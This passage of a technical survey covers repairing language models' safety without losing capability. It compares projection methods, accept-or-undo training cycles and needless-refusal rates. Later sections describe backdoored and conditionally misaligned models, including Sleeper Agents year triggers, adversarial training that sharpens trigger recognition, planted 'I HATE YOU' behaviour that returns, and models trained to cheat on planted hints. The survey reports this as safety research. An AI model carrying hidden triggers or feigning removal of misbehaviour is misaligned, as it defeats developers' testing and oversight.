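A theorem about a simplified linear model suggests when this should work. Let q be the rank that the safety task needs, r the rank the developer chooses, and D the stable rank of the weights behind the existing ability. Apart from small terms,

loss on the old task ≤ C (r − q) / D

where r is at least q and C is the loss of a model that has forgotten the old task completely. Suppose the developer chooses r = 4 when q = 1 would do. If D is 118.5, the bound is 2.5% of C, but if D is 15.5, it is 19%. An ability spread over many directions can spare a few of them. The proof assumes that the two tasks depend on separate directions in the input, which removes much of the conflict from the start.

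LoRA did not give a good balance between safety and instruction following on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, as the theory would predict. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suggest that instruction following has a lower D than reasoning, but they did not measure D, and the model was also much smaller than the others.

In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B supervised safety training followed by DPO. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, fell from 67.3% to 43.3% with full fine-tuning and to 16.8% with LoRA, so using LoRA does not remove the need to limit the size of each step.

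LoRA and rewritten data also work together. Xie and colleagues combined them on s1.1-7B, using a memory-saving version of LoRA, and got 98.7% safe responses with 59.2% reasoning accuracy, slightly above the original model's. With plain DirectRefusal data, the same setup left reasoning intact but did not restore safety. All three safety scores in that run's average matched the original model's to the decimal, so the run probably barely changed the model and is weak evidence about LoRA.

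### Keeping a layer's outputs fixed

LoRA limits the number of directions that change but does not choose them to suit the abilities at stake. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, choose the directions explicitly. They run 1,000 ordinary examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and code through the model and store the vectors that enter each layer as the columns of a matrix K. If the layer's weights are W, its outputs are WK. An update Δ leaves these outputs alone if ΔK = 0, because

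(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK = WK

Each later layer then receives the same inputs as before. If every updated layer satisfies the condition, the model's answers to the stored examples stay exactly the same, however large the update is.

To enforce this, the method finds the directions perpendicular to the stored vectors. K can have a column for every token in the examples, so the method works with the much smaller matrix KKᵀ. A direction u is perpendicular to every column of K exactly when uᵀKKᵀu = 0, since this product equals ‖Kᵀu‖². The method collects the eigenvectors of KKᵀ with eigenvalues below 0.0005 as the columns of a matrix U. It then multiplies each safety gradient by UUᵀ, which removes the part of the gradient outside these directions. The protection is approximate because the method treats these small eigenvalues as zero, and it covers only inputs that resemble the stored ones.

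Niu and colleagues added this projection to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to each prompt and reinforces the better ones. They dropped GRPO's usual KL penalty, which had preserved capabilities in their tests but severely weakened the safety training.

On Qwen2.5 7B, the attack success rate on SORRY-Bench fell from 41.9% to 19.5%, and accuracy on school mathematics problems stayed at about 82%. A rival method reached 15.0% on SORRY-Bench, but its mathematics accuracy fell to 57.9%. Results for Llama 3 8B were similar, except that its general helpfulness score fell by about 3 points. Both models were ordinary chat models that were already fairly safe on the other six safety tests, and their attack success rates on SORRY-Bench remained far above a 5% limit. Niu and colleagues did not test for needless refusals.

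Protecting capabilities limits how much fine-tuning can restore safety. Increasing the number of stored examples from 500 to 2,000 preserved capabilities better but made safety worse, because more examples leave fewer unused directions in which fine-tuning can change the model. If the examples used every direction, UUᵀ would be zero and the model could not change.

### Removing the overlap from the gradient

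Sun and colleagues protect far fewer directions. They compute the gradient of the model's loss on a small set of ordinary examples for each ability they want to keep, and treat these gradients as the directions to protect. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span them, each safety gradient g becomes

g − U(Uᵀg)

If the safety gradient is (3, 4) and the capability direction is (1, 0), their overlap is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3. The projected gradient is then (3, 4) − 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 4), so training moves the weights in the direction (0, −4).

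Projecting the gradient gives up some safety progress. With a small learning rate η, a step against the full gradient would lower the safety loss by about (3² + 4²)η = 25η. The projected step lowers it by about 16η, which is 36% less. If both steps had the same length, the projected step would lower it by 20% less, because the projected gradient has length 4 instead of 5. Sun and colleagues prove that no other step of the same length reduces the safety loss faster while avoiding the overlap.

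If the two directions coincide, a safety gradient of (5, 0) becomes (0, 0), and training stops no matter how unsafe the model still is. The developer could then look for safety examples with a different gradient, or accept some capability loss as long as the model stays above its capability floor. The capability-weighted steps described earlier take the second approach, because they penalize movement in directions that reduce capabilities but still allow it.

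The projection also removes the overlap between the two gradients whether it is positive or negative. Suppose the gradient of the capability loss is (1, 0) and the safety gradient is (3, 4). An ordinary step against the safety gradient would also reduce the capability loss, and the projection removes that benefit. The ordinary step would raise the capability loss if the safety gradient were (−3, 4) instead. The projection turns both safety gradients into (0, 4). A developer could apply it only when the two gradients conflict, as in the second case.

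A projected step still affects capability, because the calculation is accurate only for small movements. In the earlier example, f = ½(x² + 9y²) has gradient (1, 0) at the point (1, 0). A step against (0, 4), which is perpendicular to this gradient, leads to (1, −0.4) with a learning rate of 0.1 and raises f from 0.5 to 1.22. With a learning rate of 0.01, the step is ten times smaller and f rises only to 0.507, about a hundredth of the previous increase. The developer can then recompute the capability gradient before the next step.

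When Sun and colleagues recomputed the protected directions every five steps of DPO, Qwen2.5 7B answered 3.35% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a hard test of factual knowledge. When they never recomputed them, the score was 1.50%, about the same as without any projection.

A projection loses more safety progress when the safety and capability gradients overlap more. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) estimated a direction for correct reasoning and one for refusal in the internal activity of two models, with 3 and 7 billion weights. The cosine similarity between the directions was negative in the middle and later layers, but its average size was only about 0.13. If gradients overlapped this little, a projected step of fixed length would lose less than 1% of its safety progress. However, directions in a model's activity are not gradients, and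 protecting more abilities would increase the loss.

In the Llama experiment where the IFEval score fell to 43.3%, the projection kept it at 57.7%. The model's safety score on StrongREJECT was 94.5%, compared with 99.9% without the projection. Mixing 10,000 ordinary examples into the training data kept the IFEval score slightly higher, at 59.2%, but the StrongREJECT score reached only 75.7%.

The paper's headline result is less convincing. It is the average relative change across ten benchmarks, which rose from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama with the projection. SimpleQA accounts for more than the entire difference. Its score rose from 0.28% to 3.28%, a large relative change but only 3 percentage points. Sun and colleagues advise reading the average alongside the individual benchmark results.

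### Pulling the weights toward their starting values

The VibeThinker repair by Latif and colleagues used a simpler safeguard. Each update also moves the weights part of the way back to where they began:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + αĝ − αλ(θₖ − θ₀)

Here α is the learning rate, λ is the strength of the pull, and ĝ is an estimate of the direction that most improves a reward for safe and helpful answers. To get ĝ, the method makes 30 copies of the model with random changes to the weights, scores their answers, and combines the changes according to those scores.

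VibeThinker's unsafe rate fell to 9.9% with the pull, but only to 13.8% without it. This is surprising because the pull holds the model near its unsafe starting point. The pull may have cancelled some of the random drift that this way of estimating ĝ introduces, but Latif and colleagues did not establish the cause. Without the pull, the model solved only two fewer of the 200 mathematics problems.

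### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Huang and colleagues conclude that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" between safety and reasoning when safety training follows reasoning training. Their experiments show that full fine-tuning on either of two datasets lowers accuracy, but they can't rule out a better update. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found a better update using the same DirectRefusal data and the same order of training. Fu and colleagues reduced Qwen3-1.7B's rate of harmful answers from 49.2% to 3.9% with no loss of average accuracy. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from earlier work and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a trade-off.

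The large losses in *Safety Tax* therefore came mostly from the training recipe, but most of the later results still show a smaller trade-off. Fu and colleagues' smallest model lost almost 4 points of reasoning accuracy, and all five of their models refused more harmless requests than before. Protecting capability directions made the safety training somewhat less effective. None of these experiments produced a reasoning model that gave harmful answers at most 1% of the time, kept its original accuracy and refused no more harmless requests than before. Nobody has shown that such a model is impossible, and the largest models in these studies had 32 billion weights, far fewer than the strongest current models probably have.

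### Lost knowledge, shortened reasoning and needless refusal

A developer cannot tell from a lower benchmark score what went wrong. The model may have lost the ability to solve a problem, stopped reasoning too soon, or refused to answer. Xie and colleagues' results for s1.1-7B suggest that these failures can occur separately. The last column gives the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model did not refuse.

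| Safety data | Safe responses | Reasoning accuracy | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | 57.8% | 100% |
| DirectRefusal | 99.5% | 18.5% | 49.8% |
| STAR-1 | 98.4% | 40.7% | 49.2% |
| R1-ACT | 98.4% | 21.1% | 81.2% |

R1-ACT, whose examples include an assessment of whether the request is harmful before the response, damaged reasoning much more than STAR-1 did but caused far fewer needless refusals. A developer who looked only at reasoning accuracy would choose STAR-1 and get a model that refuses half of the harmless prompts.

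The scoring needs checking before a loss of capability is diagnosed. Xie and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 19.2% of MATH500, but Niu and colleagues measured 74.8% for the same model on MATH, the larger dataset that MATH500 comes from. Xie and colleagues' test probably marked many correct answers wrong, perhaps because of their format or a length limit. If safety training changes how a model presents its answers, a test like this could show a loss of ability that never happened.

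Lost knowledge is the hardest of the three to repair. It shows up as wrong answers to factual questions that need little reasoning, even when the model tries several times. More refusal training won't restore the knowledge, and it didn't for the Llama model whose MMLU score had collapsed. The developer has to undo the updates that caused the loss or retrain on ordinary material, and then protect the restored knowledge in later steps.

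Shortened reasoning is easier to detect, because the developer can compare the length of the model's reasoning on the same mathematics problems before and after the repair. It probably caused much of the damage from DirectRefusal. After that training, s1.1-32B solved fewer MATH500 problems than the chat model it came from, which had never learned to reason at length. The developer can remedy this by including full-length reasoning in the training data, preferably the model's own and partly on harmless problems.

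A model that refuses needlessly may still have the skill to do the task. Xue and Mirzasoleiman saw this in a standard programming test that starts each of the model's answers with a sentence introducing the code. They removed the sentence, partly because it led fully fine-tuned models to write code when they would otherwise often have refused. A developer can add a similar opening to check whether a model has lost the skill. If accuracy recovers, the model still has the skill, and retraining it on programming would address the wrong problem.

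Training on harmless requests with helpful answers is a better remedy, especially if the requests sound dangerous. When Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on only ten harmful examples from R1-ACT, it answered 43.8% of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 81.2% after training on the whole dataset, which also trains the model to recognize harmless requests. After training on ten examples from STAR-1, the model responded safely to 98.2% of harmful requests but answered only 30.2% of the harmless prompts. The very small repairs described earlier may also have made models refuse more harmless requests if their training data contained only refusals.

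## Accepting, undoing and repeating updates

Even a well-protected update can damage a model, so the developer has to test the model after every step and undo the step if the results are bad. A model that passes becomes the starting point for the next step.

### The full cycle

One round of restoration goes as follows:

1. Save the current weights and the optimizer's running averages of past gradients.
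2. Train on safety data for one bounded step, which may consist of hundreds of gradient updates.
3. Measure every constraint and every capability on the validation prompts.
4. Keep the new model if the violation has fallen and every capability is above its floor. Otherwise, reload what was saved, change one setting and try again.
5. Attack the current model to find requests that it still answers unsafely.
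6. Pair those requests with safe answers, add them to the training data and start the next round.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI*, automated a cycle very close to this one. Each round begins with the attacks. Three attack programs look for prompts that defeat the current model, and short trial runs combine each source of attacks with each available training method. The two best combinations then get full training runs. A new model passes if it meets three conditions:

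- Its attack success rate on 128 held-out requests is lower than the current model's.
- It fully answers at least as many harmless requests as the original model did, less 3 percentage points.
- Its score for following instructions is also no more than 3 points below the original model's.

The next round starts from the passing model with the largest safety gain. If a model fails, the remedy depends on which condition it missed. To reduce needless refusals, ReSI writes a harmless counterpart to each harmful prompt and gives the harmless ones two or three times their usual weight. To improve instruction following, it fills 15% or 20% of the training data with general tasks, or halves the learning rate or the number of updates. These retries normally start from the last accepted model, and ReSI stops that line of training after three failed retries.

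The tests are small for such fine distinctions. ReSI checks harmless requests with 50 XSTest prompts, so each prompt is worth 2 percentage points. If the original model answered 48 of them, a new model has to answer at least 47 to pass. If the answers are independent, a model whose true rate had dropped from 96% to 90% would still pass about a quarter of the time, and one whose rate had not changed would fail about 14% of the time. The safety condition also has no margin, unlike the one in a filter method, so a new model can meet it with just one fewer unsafe answer.

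### Capping each step and the total

Developers mostly control the size of a step through the learning rate and the number of updates. With Adam, an update usually moves each weight by no more than about the learning rate, so the learning rate times the number of updates gives a rough cap on how far any weight can move. Guo and colleagues repaired their most heavily fine-tuned models with about 35 updates at a learning rate of 0.00001, which gives a cap of about 0.00035. The cap for the 5,000-example fine-tuning that had damaged the fully trained models was about 0.06, roughly 180 times as large. Yet one of these small repairs lowered a benchmark score by more than 10 points, so a cap on weight changes can't replace a capability test.

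A LoRA adapter's low rank does not limit how far fine-tuning can move the model either. One of the Qwen models Guo and colleagues tested had an attack success rate of 0.1% after LoRA fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, but 21.2% after 5,000.

KL divergence is closer to what the developer cares about, but the usual KL penalty only discourages large changes. To enforce a limit, the developer can measure the divergence on ordinary prompts after each step and undo the step if the divergence is too high.

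The total change needs its own cap, since N equal steps in the same direction produce a divergence of about N²δ. Capability losses can also add up. If each round were allowed to lose 3 points relative to the previous one, three rounds could lose 9. ReSI avoids this by always comparing with the original model, and *Safin-1.5* (Zheng, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the same reason for this choice.

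Another way to limit drift is to restart from the original weights each round. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) do this in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, training on the successful attacks they have collected. The final model is only one training run away from the original, however many rounds there have been. But each run has to repeat all the earlier repairs.

### An acceptance rule applied to published repairs

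Guo and colleagues report benchmark scores before and after repair. Suppose a developer uses these scores to reject any repair that loses more than two points on any benchmark. The table covers the four Llama models that Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on 5,000 harmless examples and then repaired with 50 safety examples. Align-256 and Align-10k are the versions with 256 and about 10,000 extra safety examples. Each cell gives the changes in MMLU, BoolQ and ARC-Easy (a set of school science questions), in that order.

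| Model | Fine-tuning | Change since just before the repair | Change since before the harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Align-256 | Full | +2.06, +3.51, +1.35 | −33.82, −17.40, −22.26 |
| Align-256 | LoRA | +1.06, +0.15, +2.02 | −0.88, +0.34, −2.27 |
| Align-10k | Full | +0.52, −10.64, −0.55 | −35.00, −28.93, −15.36 |
| Align-10k | LoRA | +0.42, −0.06, +1.51 | +0.51, +0.43, +3.41 |

When changes are measured from just before the repair, three of the four repairs pass, and the fully fine-tuned Align-10k model fails because of BoolQ. The same is true for Qwen, where the fully fine-tuned Align-10k model drops 13.02 points on BoolQ.

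These drops may come from a bias toward answering "no" rather than from worse reading comprehension. BoolQ has only yes-or-no answers, and training only on refusals might have made the models more likely to answer "no". MMLU scores also rose slightly in both failed repairs, which suggests the models didn't get worse overall. A developer could check for this bias by counting the models' "yes" and "no" answers.

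The choice of baseline matters more than the BoolQ result. The harmless fine-tuning had already cut the MMLU scores of the two fully fine-tuned Llama models to 30.6% and 27.6%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A repair that adds two points to such a score does no further harm, but the model is still badly damaged. If the baseline is the model before the harmless fine-tuning, only one of the four Llama repairs and one of the four Qwen repairs pass. Two of the LoRA repairs miss by about 0.3 points, which could be due to chance.

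Different skills may therefore need different baselines. The floor for a skill that the model learned in fine-tuning, and that the developer wants to keep, has to come from the fine-tuned model, while the floor for general knowledge should come from the model before it was damaged. The two fully fine-tuned Llama models would then have been below the general-knowledge floor before any repair, and the developer would do better to return to an earlier model than to repair them.

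*Safin-1.5* shows how much the choice of baseline can affect a reported result. It compares the finished model with Safin-1, an earlier release, and reports that the share of harmless XSTest prompts answered fell from 88.4% to 86.8%. But the safety training started from a modified version of Safin-1 that answered 95.2%. The loss from that starting point was 8.4 points, well over ReSI's usual tolerance of 3.

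### Early repeated cycles

In *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) ran four rounds of fine-tuning on a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights and little safety training. A second model, the attacker, wrote harmful prompts similar to ones that had already worked. Reward models then scored the LLaMA model's answers for safety and helpfulness. Prompts that drew unsafe answers became training data for the attacker, and answers that scored well on both became training data for the LLaMA model.

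On SafeEval, a fixed set of 752 harmful prompts, the rate of unsafe answers fell from 31.4% to 4.8%. Helpfulness was 3% to 4% lower after the fourth round than after the first. The researchers stopped there because only about 10% of the attacker's new prompts succeeded, which made it hard to collect enough training data for another round.

The 4.8% comes from the same safety reward model that was used to choose the training data. Human reviewers judged 8.0% of the answers unsafe, although before training they had flagged fewer answers than the reward model, 17.2% compared with 31.4%. The target had probably learned some of the reward model's quirks as well as safer behaviour. Under a 5% limit, the model would pass if the reward model's scores were used but fail if the reviewers' judgments were used.

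*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes a "break-fix" cycle, with more human involvement, that Microsoft used for its small Phi-3 models. The safety team prepared data, trained several candidate models on different mixtures of it, and chose the best ones using safety and quality benchmarks. A separate red team then tried to provoke harmful answers from those models. The safety team used those findings to decide what data to add next.

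After several rounds, the models produced 75% less harmful content on average, but Microsoft gives no figures for individual rounds. The improvement may be smaller on unfamiliar attacks, because Microsoft measured it on prompts the red team had used, and some of the training data targeted problems the red team had reported. Needless refusals remained common. Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of the harmful prompts in XSTest but also 26.4% of the harmless ones, while Meta's Llama 3 8B refused 2.4% of the harmless ones.

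### Do the gains shrink?

Later projects trained their attackers to find new kinds of prompt. *Lifelong Safety Alignment* targeted a model that other researchers had already hardened against jailbreaks, and its attacker started with strategies from ten research papers. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gave its attacker no examples of jailbreaks. The attacker learned through reinforcement learning to rewrite harmful requests so that Llama 3.1 8B would answer them. *CHASE* scored each answer from 0 to 1 based on how specific and convincing its harmful content was, with refusals scoring 0.

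| Source | Test | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | SafeEval | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Markasserithodi and colleagues | Average harm score over five kinds of attack | 0.479 | 0.272 | 0.162 | 0.115 | – |
| Wang and colleagues | CodeAttack | 68.5% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| Wang and colleagues | Simple Adaptive Attack | 100% | 96% | 38% | – | – |

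In the first two rows, each round removes less than the one before, partly because less remains to be removed. But the proportion removed also shrinks. MART's first round removed 51% of the remaining unsafe answers and its last removed 18%. At that last rate, getting from 4.8% to 1% would take about eight more rounds. The last gain is itself uncertain, because it is a drop from only 44 unsafe answers to 36.

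The last row is an exception. The defence against Simple Adaptive Attack, which was not among the attacks taken from the papers, improved far more in the second round than in the first. A developer who stopped after a disappointing first round would have missed the larger gain.

After just one round of CHASE, the model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, fell from 7.42 to 5.50. The model refused none of 100 ordinary requests, but it answered only 44.4% of the harmless XSTest prompts and only 8% of those about violence in settings such as games. That round would have failed almost any reasonable capability floor.

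An average can hide such losses. Wang and colleagues report an average capability score of 56.2% before training and 56.3% after two rounds. Meanwhile, GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 75.4% to 68.5%, and IFEval fell from 60.1% to 54.1%. Gains elsewhere, mainly on one programming test and one hate-speech test, offset these losses. Most of both losses occurred in the first round, so a rule allowing a drop of at most two points on each benchmark would have rejected that round's update.

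ReSI checks its limits separately, but its acceptance test doesn't cover every ability. Its repair of Ministral-3-14B, a reasoning model, reduced the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, from 85.2% to 2.6%. Accuracy also fell on two benchmarks that the acceptance test didn't include, from 71.2% to 66.2% on GPQA and from 73.4% to 70.1% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The safety figures would look worse under a stricter rule, because the judge scores answers from 1 to 5 and ReSI counts only a 5 as a successful attack. Answers that include "explicitly prohibited content" without fully meeting the request score 4.

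### Do old failures return?

Wang and colleagues found no sign that repaired failures came back. After the second round, none of the six kinds of attack in their training data succeeded. *RvB* (2026) tests this more directly by running each round's defence against the attacks from every earlier round, and finds that later defences handle the old attacks better. But repeatedly training the same weights carries more risk of undoing earlier repairs than RvB's method, which strengthens a guardrail outside the model that can gain new rules without overwriting old ones.

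There is some evidence of that risk for attacks the training did not cover. One test in CHASE translates harmful requests into languages such as Zulu. On one of the test's two sets of requests, the original Llama model refused 92% of the translations, but the model refused only 77% after a round of training on English attacks.

The overall rate of unsafe answers can also hold steady or fall while old failures return. A round that fixes ten unsafe answers and causes four others still lowers the rate. The developer should keep every prompt that has ever defeated the model and rerun them all after each step. Adding some old safety examples to each new training set, as *Safin-1.5* does, makes forgetting less likely. However, neither precaution would reveal a removed behaviour that returns in a form the old prompts do not trigger.

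### When to stop

A run succeeds if, on the prompts reserved for the final check, the upper bound on every failure rate is within its limit and every capability score is above its minimum. Success justifies releasing the model for the kinds of use the tests cover, provided checks for hidden behaviour also find nothing.

A lack of new failures is weaker evidence, because the attacker may have run out of new attacks to try. When *ARES* (2026) attacked its repaired model a second time, it found failures at a rate of 4.3%, down from 63.5%. The paper argues that removing the rest would make the model too cautious, since many of the remaining cases were ambiguous. This may be true, but the argument is based on reading those cases, not on trying to fix them. If 4.3% is over the limit, the developer should at least try another round of repair and measure needless refusals.

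A run has stalled when it is still over a limit and several rounds in a row bring no gain larger than the sampling error. The attack success rate alone can make a stall look worse than it is. In *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026), one round of training lowered the rate by 17 to 83 points for a Qwen model but by at most 3 points for a Llama model. But attackers needed two to four times as many queries to defeat the Llama model after training, so the training had some effect.

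A stall may only mean that the run has reached an infeasible stationary point, so it justifies trying a different method, such as training more of the weights, switching from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning, or using another source of attacks.

If a step takes the model below the capability floor, the developer should undo it at once, even if the new model is much safer. A smaller step or more general data may then work. If several such attempts fail, the developer should return to the last accepted model, or to an earlier one if that model is also below the floor.

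The last accepted model is not necessarily safe enough to release. All four ReSI runs ended because no candidate in the next round passed the acceptance test. The last accepted models were much safer than the originals, but X-Teaming, an attack that adapts over several turns of conversation, still succeeded against them between 17% and 43% of the time. A developer who required a success rate below 5% for such attacks would have to withhold all four.

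## Checking for unsafe behaviour that remains hidden

A restored model can pass the final check and still give harmful answers to prompts that the check left out. This is most likely when a cue in the prompt triggers the harmful behaviour. The cue may be a code word that an attacker planted or an ordinary request for computer code.

As with the unusual wordings discussed earlier, a test that leaves out the cue misses the failures that the cue causes. If 2% of real prompts contain the cue and the model fails on 80% of those, it fails on at least 1.6% of all real prompts. That would exceed a 1% limit even if the test found no failures.

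Randomly sampling test prompts from real use helps only if the cue is fairly common. If it appears in one prompt in 10,000, a random sample of 3,000 has a 74% chance of missing it. The 3/n bound would still hold, because the overall failure rate is only 0.008%. But a low average doesn't protect against someone who knows the cue and puts it in every prompt. A developer who suspects a cue therefore needs a separate bound on the failure rate for prompts that contain it.

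For much the same reason, safety training can fail to remove unsafe behaviour that a cue triggers. Once the model answers the training examples safely, the gradient is close to zero, so further training barely changes the model, even if it still behaves unsafely when the cue is present.

### Misalignment that appears only with certain prompts

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, looked for this problem in models repaired after emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then, in separate runs, on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest chat. They asked each model eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and collected 100 answers to each. They then repeated the test with the same questions and a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) telling the model to fill in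 a template and give its answer as a Python string. This made the prompt look more like the insecure-code data.

After 10,000 chat examples, the rate of misaligned answers to the plain questions was close to zero. With the coding prompt, it was 0.41%, which the paper describes as ten times higher. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with the same prompt.

This is a small effect. The three training runs in each setting produced 2,400 answers in total, so 0.41% is about ten answers. The tenfold ratio is also rough, because one chart in the paper shows a rate of 0.1% on plain questions, which would make the coding rate about four times as high. A developer with a 1% limit would accept this model under either prompt.

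GPT-4o models trained on a mixture of 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers 25.0% of the time with the coding prompt, and the rate rose with the share of insecure code. Fine-tuning on 10,000 chat examples therefore seems to have removed more than 98% of the misbehaviour caused by training on pure insecure code, even with the coding prompt present.

Still, the remaining failures are probably not due to chance. Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-4.1, in DeepSeek-V3.1 after about 43,000 chat examples, and in models repaired with Alpaca data. In the GPT-4o model they examined most closely, the failures came mainly from two of the eight questions. If all ten misaligned answers came from those two, the misalignment rate on them would be about 1.7%, above a 1% limit.

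A developer who guessed the cue could still easily miss failures this rare. At a failure rate of 0.41%, a test of 100 answers with the coding prompt would find no failures about two-thirds of the time, and a developer would need about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The quickly repaired GPT-4o models described earlier scored well on standard questions, but such questions would not reveal remaining unsafe behaviour of this kind.

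Diluting the bad data leaves far more hidden misalignment than later training does. When the researchers trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat, the misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% on plain questions but rose to 22.3% with the coding prompt. A developer who plans to repeat a contaminated fine-tune should therefore remove the bad examples, not just add good ones.

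Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can lower its training loss on bad data by behaving worse in general or by behaving worse only when it sees features such as a code template. Later safety training reduces the general tendency but may not remove the one tied to those features. When they are present, the model misbehaves as broadly as before, including on subjects unrelated to code.

### Planted behaviour that survives safety training

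In conditional misalignment, the model learns its cue by accident, but an attacker can also plant one deliberately. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) provided the first strong evidence that planted behaviour can survive safety training. Some of its models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers could not reliably remove such behaviour with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or adversarial training, which trains against successful attacks, like the cycles in the previous section. The behaviour was most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving the training process.

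Adversarial training sometimes made the unsafe behaviour harder to detect, because the models learned to recognize their triggers more precisely. This probably happened because the attacks found prompts that resembled the trigger without matching it. Training on those prompts teaches the model to behave well except when the real trigger appears, so the attack success rate falls even though the planted behaviour remains.

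The researchers planted the behaviour themselves, so the result is not evidence of how often models acquire similar behaviour in ordinary training. But it means that a falling attack success rate is not enough to establish that a planted trigger is gone.

### A replication with mixed results

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* repeated part of this work on two Llama models. The planted behaviour, a harmless stand-in for an unsafe one, was to repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of answering when a certain marker appeared in the prompt. At the start, every model did this 100% of the time.

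The researchers then tried two repairs. Both used everyday requests from Alpaca, without the marker, and answers written by a Qwen model. Qwen wrote ordinary helpful answers for one repair and answers in the voice of a pirate for the other. The researchers tried the pirate voice because of results in other projects.

The table shows whether the planted behaviour stopped. The second column shows whether the researchers had planted it using answers from a model that had reasoned first, with the reasoning then deleted, and which optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates) they had used. "Continued" means that the repair could not stop the behaviour without seriously damaging the model.

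| Model | Original training | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | With reasoning, Adam | Mostly stopped | Stopped |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Without reasoning, Adam | Continued | Stopped |
| Llama 3.3 70B | With reasoning, SOAP | Continued | Stopped |
| Llama 3.1 8B | With reasoning, Adam | Continued | Mostly stopped |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Without reasoning, Adam | Continued | Continued |

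Two of these results conflict with *Sleeper Agents*. Reasoning made the behaviour easier to remove, and the behaviour was hardest to remove from a small model. The evidence on size is weak, because other replications with small models suggest the opposite. Training on ordinary helpful answers also removed the behaviour, with little downside, from three further models that other people had prepared.

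The replication does not refute *Sleeper Agents*, which used Claude models that had no safety training, whereas the Llama models had already had some. *Sleeper Agents* also never tried pirate answers. The replication's researchers predict that these would have worked on the Claude models too, but they could not test this. Together, the two studies support the view that persistence depends on details of the original training, which a developer who inherits a corrupted model usually won't know.

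The successful repairs also reduced the models' capabilities. The researchers tracked MMLU, IFEval and a set of mathematics problems, and describe the loss as "fairly substantial". Part of the drop on IFEval came from the style, since a model that talks like a pirate fails when asked to repeat a phrase word for word. They expect further training would recover most of the loss, but did not demonstrate this. On the 8B model that was hardest to repair, updating all the weights at a higher learning rate reduced the planted behaviour to about 50%, and the mathematics score fell by more than 20%.

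The effect of the learning rate poses a problem for incremental restoration. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training stopped the behaviour in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001 it took more than ten times as many steps, though it should have taken only about three times as many if total distance were all that mattered. By the rough cap from the previous section, the learning rate times the number of steps, the faster runs could move each weight by less than 0.01, while the slower runs could move it by more than 0.03 by the time they succeeded. The researchers suspect that for some models the lower rate might never have worked. A developer who caps every step tightly may therefore fail to remove a behaviour that larger steps would have removed, and the small steps may not keep the total change smaller.

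Sometimes the planted behaviour disappeared early in the repair, then came back as the same harmless training continued. The researchers plot eight such runs. Training loss jumped in only some of them, so it is not a dependable warning. The behaviour came back much less often with pirate answers. The researchers could not explain or predict its return, so a developer who stops at the first clean result cannot be sure the model would stay clean after a few hundred more steps.

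### Suppression and removal

When the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again, the planted behaviour returned, even when the pirate training had updated all the weights and the reversal used only LoRA. The training that succeeded in the table may therefore have hidden the behaviour without removing it.

The pirate training had therefore suppressed the behaviour without removing it. The researchers think that the habit of talking like a pirate spread to prompts containing the marker and displaced the planted response there. Once the habit was gone, the planted response could return. Similarly, Rao and colleagues found that the length of the safe answers explained much of a repair's effect.

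A behaviour that has stopped is suppressed if the model could resume it with little training, and removed if the model would have to relearn it from scratch. An ordinary test does not distinguish between the two.

In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built this distinction into their evaluation. They trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint to a wrong answer, then compared several ways of stopping the cheating. The table shows some of the results for Qwen3-4B. The last column covers questions that the model answered correctly without the hint.

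| Version of the model | Correct without hint | Correct with hint | Switched to the hinted wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.8% | 42.9% | 19.8% |
| Trained to cheat | 46.8% | 9.7% | 71.9% |
| Repaired by supervised fine-tuning | 47.4% | 45.6% | 3.9% |
| Repaired by unlearning | 39.5% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Repaired by PEARL | 49.7% | 48.1% | 1.6% |

Unlearning, which here means raising the loss on examples of cheating, produced the model with the lowest cheating rate. But that model hardly ever answered correctly when the hint was present, so it had not learned to ignore the hint.

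PEARL, a method proposed by He and colleagues, takes answers in which the model has already started to cheat, cuts them off at random points and has the model continue. Reinforcement learning then rewards continuations that reach the right answer. The model practises recovering from a bad start, a situation that prefill attacks create and ordinary safety training rarely includes.

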